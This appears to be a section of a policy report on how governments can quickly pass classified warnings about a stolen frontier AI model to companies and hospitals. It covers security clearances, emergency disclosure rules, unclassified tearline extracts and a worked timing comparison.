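At that pace, someone who applied on 5 December 2026 would get a Top Secret clearance in early August 2027. The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives much shorter times, 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, but these cover only the investigation stage and the fastest 90% of cases. A company that planned around the 57 days could wait about six months longer than it expected.

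Officials can move faster for a single briefing. In 2013, the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and told them who was behind the traffic floods that had hit their websites. The executives joined a secure video conference from more than 40 FBI offices, according to Reuters. The attacks had been going on for months by then, so this is only weak evidence that officials can arrange such a briefing over a weekend.

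When there is an imminent threat to life, the 2009 classification order's emergency exception also lets an agency's head, or an official the head has appointed, brief people without clearances. They must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum. A planned attack on a hospital should qualify, but a theft with no known target might not. Each agency should appoint someone to cover nights and weekends, when its head may be hard to reach.

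### Britain's part-time secondees

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) brings in some industry staff through its Industry 100 scheme. They work there between one day a week and one day a month, according to the NCSC. Their employers keep paying them, which is meant to preserve their independence, and all of them need a Security Check clearance.

Unlike a briefing, a secondee can help officials understand a report while they are still deciding what it means. A developer's engineer would know that a rented cluster of a certain size could run a frontier model, which an analyst may not realise. But a secondee who comes in one day a week is unlikely to be there when an alert arrives, and certainly not on a Friday evening. The scheme would help most in the weekend theft if it had already given the developer's staff and the agency's analysts each other's phone numbers.

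The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered something loosely similar. It gave officials until early October to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who could support the government.

### Clearances and classified work at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic already have cleared staff. In 2025, Anthropic told Congress that the US intelligence community was using its Claude Gov models (U.S. Congress, 2025). That year, OpenAI advertised for a head of industrial security who had built secure rooms from scratch (*Head of Industrial Security*, copy posted by Glynn Capital). It has since advertised for a manager to run security for its most restricted government programmes (*Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*) and for a specialist to handle clearances and briefings (*Personnel Security Specialist*).

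Anthropic's team seems to be smaller. Its advertisement for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* is for the second hire on the team that manages its facility clearances. These jobs exist to support classified contracts. A salesperson in Washington with a clearance would be of little help in finding stolen weights, and the advertisements don't show whether anyone on the companies' incident teams has one.

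Warnings could also reach companies through the government's testing arrangements. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Its original members included the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and ten national laboratories, and by May it had participants from more than 10 agencies (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

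TRAINS brings together many of the people who would have useful information about a stolen model. But it was set up for research and testing, and its host, CAISI, is struggling. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

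Some test results are classified. The White House order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and lets officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework accompanying the process was still unpublished in September. At midnight on Friday, the developer may therefore have to estimate what a thief could do with its model without seeing the government's assessment.

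The June memorandum came closer to an exchange of warnings. It directed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, and suggested sharing threat intelligence, running joint attack exercises and helping vet staff. That deadline passed in early October, and there is little public information about the results.

### The unclassified extract

American intelligence agencies call a shareable extract a tearline, because it traditionally sat below a line where an official could tear the page. ODNI, the office that oversees these agencies, sets the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The extract must give the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details, and agencies should write it for the "broadest possible readership" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012).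 An extract can still be classified at a lower level, but one for engineers and hospitals has to be unclassified.

Suppose that at noon UTC on Saturday, an informant tells an American agency that a criminal gang has the stolen model. The agency could turn the report into an extract like this:

| The informant's report | The extract | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| A gang member described the plan | An attack is likely | Only a few people knew the plan |
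| The attack starts at noon on Sunday | It may start this weekend | The exact time would show that someone had talked |
| The gang rented 12 machines from a European provider under a false name | Look for new customers with several powerful machines | A provider could notice this pattern by itself |
| The gang's name | Nothing | Hospitals can defend themselves without it |

The finished text could read:

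A warning to companies might read: "This warning was issued on Saturday at 14:00 UTC. Someone has stolen a powerful AI model and will probably use it to attack hospital networks before Monday. We have moderate confidence in this assessment. You may pass this warning to hospitals and cloud providers in any country, but do not publish it. Cloud providers should look for customers who have rented several AI machines since 18:00 UTC on Friday, loaded a very large file and begun probing hospital systems. They should block that traffic, save the logs and call us. Hospitals should switch off any remote access that patient care does not depend on and call in the staff they would need to work without the network. Our duty desk is open at all hours on [number]. We will send the next update at 20:00 UTC."

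The developer's own notice reported the theft and the time of the transfer, so including them doesn't point to the informant. An agency can write a more specific extract when companies have already reported much of what happened, so companies have a self-interested reason to report early.

The agency should also phone the European provider and ask it to look at a specific account. The call would reveal more than the extract, but to only one company, and it could save hours of searching. If few people know about the account, the agency may still have to forgo the call to protect the informant.

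### Who may read it and who has to act

Many of the engineers who would have to act on a warning can't get a security clearance because, with rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The share without American citizenship must be lower, since the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere. Even so, the person who best understands the stolen files may not be a citizen.

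Officials also regard employing foreign staff as a risk in itself. In a court filing quoted in JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's many Chinese employees increased the danger because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige them to help the Chinese state. Just Security recommends matching the checks to each person's access, with light screening for most staff and rigorous vetting for the few who can move model weights. Government help would matter because California law lets employees see some of the background reports that employers commission, which makes confidential counterintelligence checks difficult. Such vetting could help a developer decide who should receive a sensitive but unclassified extract of a warning, but it wouldn't entitle a foreign engineer to read the classified original.

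A cleared employee, such as the developer's security chief, can read the informant's report in a secure room but can't repeat it to the engineers outside. An unexplained order might work for something simple, such as blocking an address, but people search badly when they don't know what they are looking for. The company and the agency could agree in advance on a few measures that a cleared employee may order without giving a reason, such as freezing all transfers of model weights.

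An international alerting body would probably receive no classified information. Some alliances do share it. NATO, for example, has its own classification system, and its member states grant security clearances to the people who use it. The United States is very unlikely to accept anything similar in a body that includes China, so the body should be designed to work with unclassified extracts alone. Even then, American officials will write more cautiously if they know Chinese officials will read the extracts. They could send the hospital's government a fuller version separately if the two countries have an agreement on protecting classified information, but many countries have no such agreement with the United States.

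### Do clearances cost companies trust abroad?

A foreign customer could reasonably worry that a developer with cleared staff will start working for American intelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already hired from the CIA and has a former NSA director on its board. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats from its own staff, and a former CIA deputy director advises it. Both companies have good defensive reasons for these ties, because foreign spies are targeting them, but customers abroad may find it hard to tell defence from collaboration.

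Washington has also interfered in developers' dealings with a close ally. It asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is reassuring, but a British official who receives a developer's warning might still wonder what Washington had asked the developer to leave out.

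Companies that rely on government contracts for access to intelligence also risk losing it if those contracts end. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the White House lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. A developer in conflict with the administration might therefore need an exception to keep receiving warnings about threats to its own models.

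Most of the suspicion probably comes from selling AI to intelligence agencies, so giving an incident lead a security clearance would add little to it for OpenAI and Anthropic. A European cloud provider with no American government business has much more to lose. Companies can limit the damage by keeping the staff who receive warnings away from intelligence contracts, refusing requests for customer data through that channel, and publishing the number of these staff. Foreign governments couldn't fully verify any of this. An unclassified extract avoids much of the problem, since the company can show its customers exactly what it received.

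### More clearances or faster extracts?

The example below compares the options starting at noon on Saturday, 24 hours before the attack on the hospital. The assumed times are 3 hours to get a cleared employee to a secure room, 6 hours to approve a text for uncleared readers (2 if the agency has a template ready), and 2 hours for an emergency disclosure.

| Approach | When engineers can start | Time left before the attack |
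|---|---|---|
| Apply for a new clearance | Months later | None |
| Brief a cleared employee, then write an extract | Saturday 21:00 | 15 hours |
| Write an extract immediately | Saturday 18:00 | 18 hours |
| Write an extract from a template | Saturday 14:00 | 22 hours |
| Use the emergency exception for a few engineers | Saturday 14:00 | 22 hours, but hospitals and other companies hear nothing |

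There seem to be no public figures on how long agencies take to approve extracts, so the real numbers could be quite different. The order of the first four rows depends less on those numbers. Briefing a cleared employee doesn't remove the need for an extract, because somebody still has to approve what the engineers can be told.

Faster extracts should therefore be the priority, and the 2012 directive already gives American agencies a basis for writing them. Each frontier developer and large cloud provider also needs a few people with security clearances. They can tell the agency's drafters which details engineers need, and they can receive information too sensitive for any extract, such as the name of an employee whom the agency suspects of helping the thief. If a company has three such people, each reachable on half of all weekends, and their absences are independent, the agency has about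 an 88% chance of reaching at least one on a given weekend (1 − 0.5³).

Intelligence agencies have a legitimate reason to resist issuing an extract, because one that exposes an informant could get that person killed and would end the warnings from that source. But officials may also withhold too much, since they are likely to be blamed for exposing a source, while few people will ever learn of a warning they held back. An agency that refuses to issue an extract during an AI emergency should have to record its reason, and a second senior official should review the refusal within the hour, while the hospital can still use the answer.
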